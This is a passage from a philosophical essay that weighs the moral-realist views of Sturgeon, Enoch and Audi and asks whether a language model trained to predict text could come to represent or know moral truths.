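Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in the 1985 essay *Moral Explanations* that people often explain events by moral facts. Hitler's moral depravity helps explain what he did, and what he did helps explain why we believe he was depraved. If he hadn't been depraved, he wouldn't have done those things, and we wouldn't believe he was depraved. If the children's act hadn't been wrong, it would have had to differ in some other way too. They might have been combing the cat, for example, and you wouldn't have condemned them. Sturgeon thinks Harman can deny that wrongness explains your judgment only by assuming from the start that there are no moral facts.

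If Sturgeon is right, moral facts could be among the causes of text, and a model might predict text better by representing them. Broken promises, thefts and rigged elections have little in common physically, but they all tend to lead to resentment, protests and apologies. A model could predict these reactions more simply with a single category for wrongs than with a separate one for each kind. The category could help before anyone has formed a moral belief, for instance if an unjust law makes later unrest more likely. But a category such as "things people come to resent" might predict the same text just as well. To show that the model had found wrongness itself, Sturgeon's defenders would need cases where the two categories predict different text and tracking wrongness lowers the loss.

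David Enoch defends a kind of realism that gives up Sturgeon's reply. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he argues that moral facts are objective, aren't part of the natural world and cause nothing, so he doesn't try to show that they explain our observations. He argues instead that we can be justified in believing in something because we can't deliberate without it. When Ruth asks herself what she should do on Saturday, she is trying to find the right answer, which makes sense only if she thinks there is one. Enoch compares this with believing in electrons because scientists can't explain their observations without them.

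This gives a text predictor no reason to represent moral truth. Predicting what Gwen will write isn't deliberating about what to do. An assistant that has to decide whether to help someone break a promise might be in a position more like Ruth's, if it really deliberates.

Enoch must also explain why people's moral beliefs would match facts that never influenced them. He suggests that survival, or whatever evolution selects for, is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, such as the belief that parents should look after their children. These beliefs therefore tend to be true, although their truth did not cause them. Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral claim, that survival is good, to explain how we can trust moral claims. Enoch replies that any explanation of why our beliefs are reliable has to rely on some of them.

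If the explanation works, this match carries over from writers to their text, and from the text to a model that learns from it. The model could end up with many true moral beliefs even though moral truth had no effect on its training. It would also pick up the mismatches. For example, evolution may have favoured caring about one's own group over strangers, and many people have written in defence of doing so. Training on text prediction would correct this only through other people's arguments.

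A model can learn truths even if they have no causal influence. Many philosophers think numbers don't cause anything either, but models learn to multiply from text because people have a method that usually gives the right answer, and the method affects what they write. But Kilov and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor of people's answers to maths problems would reproduce their errors, which isn't mathematical competence. A model that had learned the method could find those errors by doing the calculations. To find errors in ethics, it would need a comparable way to check a principle that nearly everyone accepts.

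### Principles that understanding could justify

In *The Good in the Right* (2004), Robert Audi says he thinks some moral principles are self-evident, such as that having promised to do something is a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it. In his sense, a principle is self-evident if anyone who adequately understands it is justified in believing it, and anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. Such a principle needn't be obvious, and understanding it adequately may take a lot of thought. People can also understand it without believing it, perhaps because they are committed to a theory that rules it out.

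On Audi's view, neither the student nor the model has to rely on testimony forever. If a model adequately understood the principle about promises, it would be justified in believing the principle regardless of how many people had written that it was true. The principle wouldn't need to have caused anything. Of these four views, Audi's most favours the idea that learning to predict arguments could lead to moral knowledge, because predicting arguments rewards much of what adequate understanding seems to involve. A good predictor has to work out what follows from the principle, apply it to cases like Omar's, and distinguish it from the stricter principle that promises must never be broken.

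But Audi's view makes the earlier objections matter more. If adequate understanding requires feeling, or contact with something outside words, a model that only predicts text lacks that understanding and gains no justification from it. And if the model merely predicts what people who accept the principle would say, it may have a justification for a belief it doesn't hold.

Disagreement is also a problem for the view. Some consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, deny that a promise is a reason in its own right, yet they seem to understand the principle as well as anyone. Audi can reply that their theory keeps them from believing what their understanding would justify, but they can say the same about his intuitions. A model trained on both sides' arguments could write either reply, so its fluency wouldn't show whose understanding is adequate.
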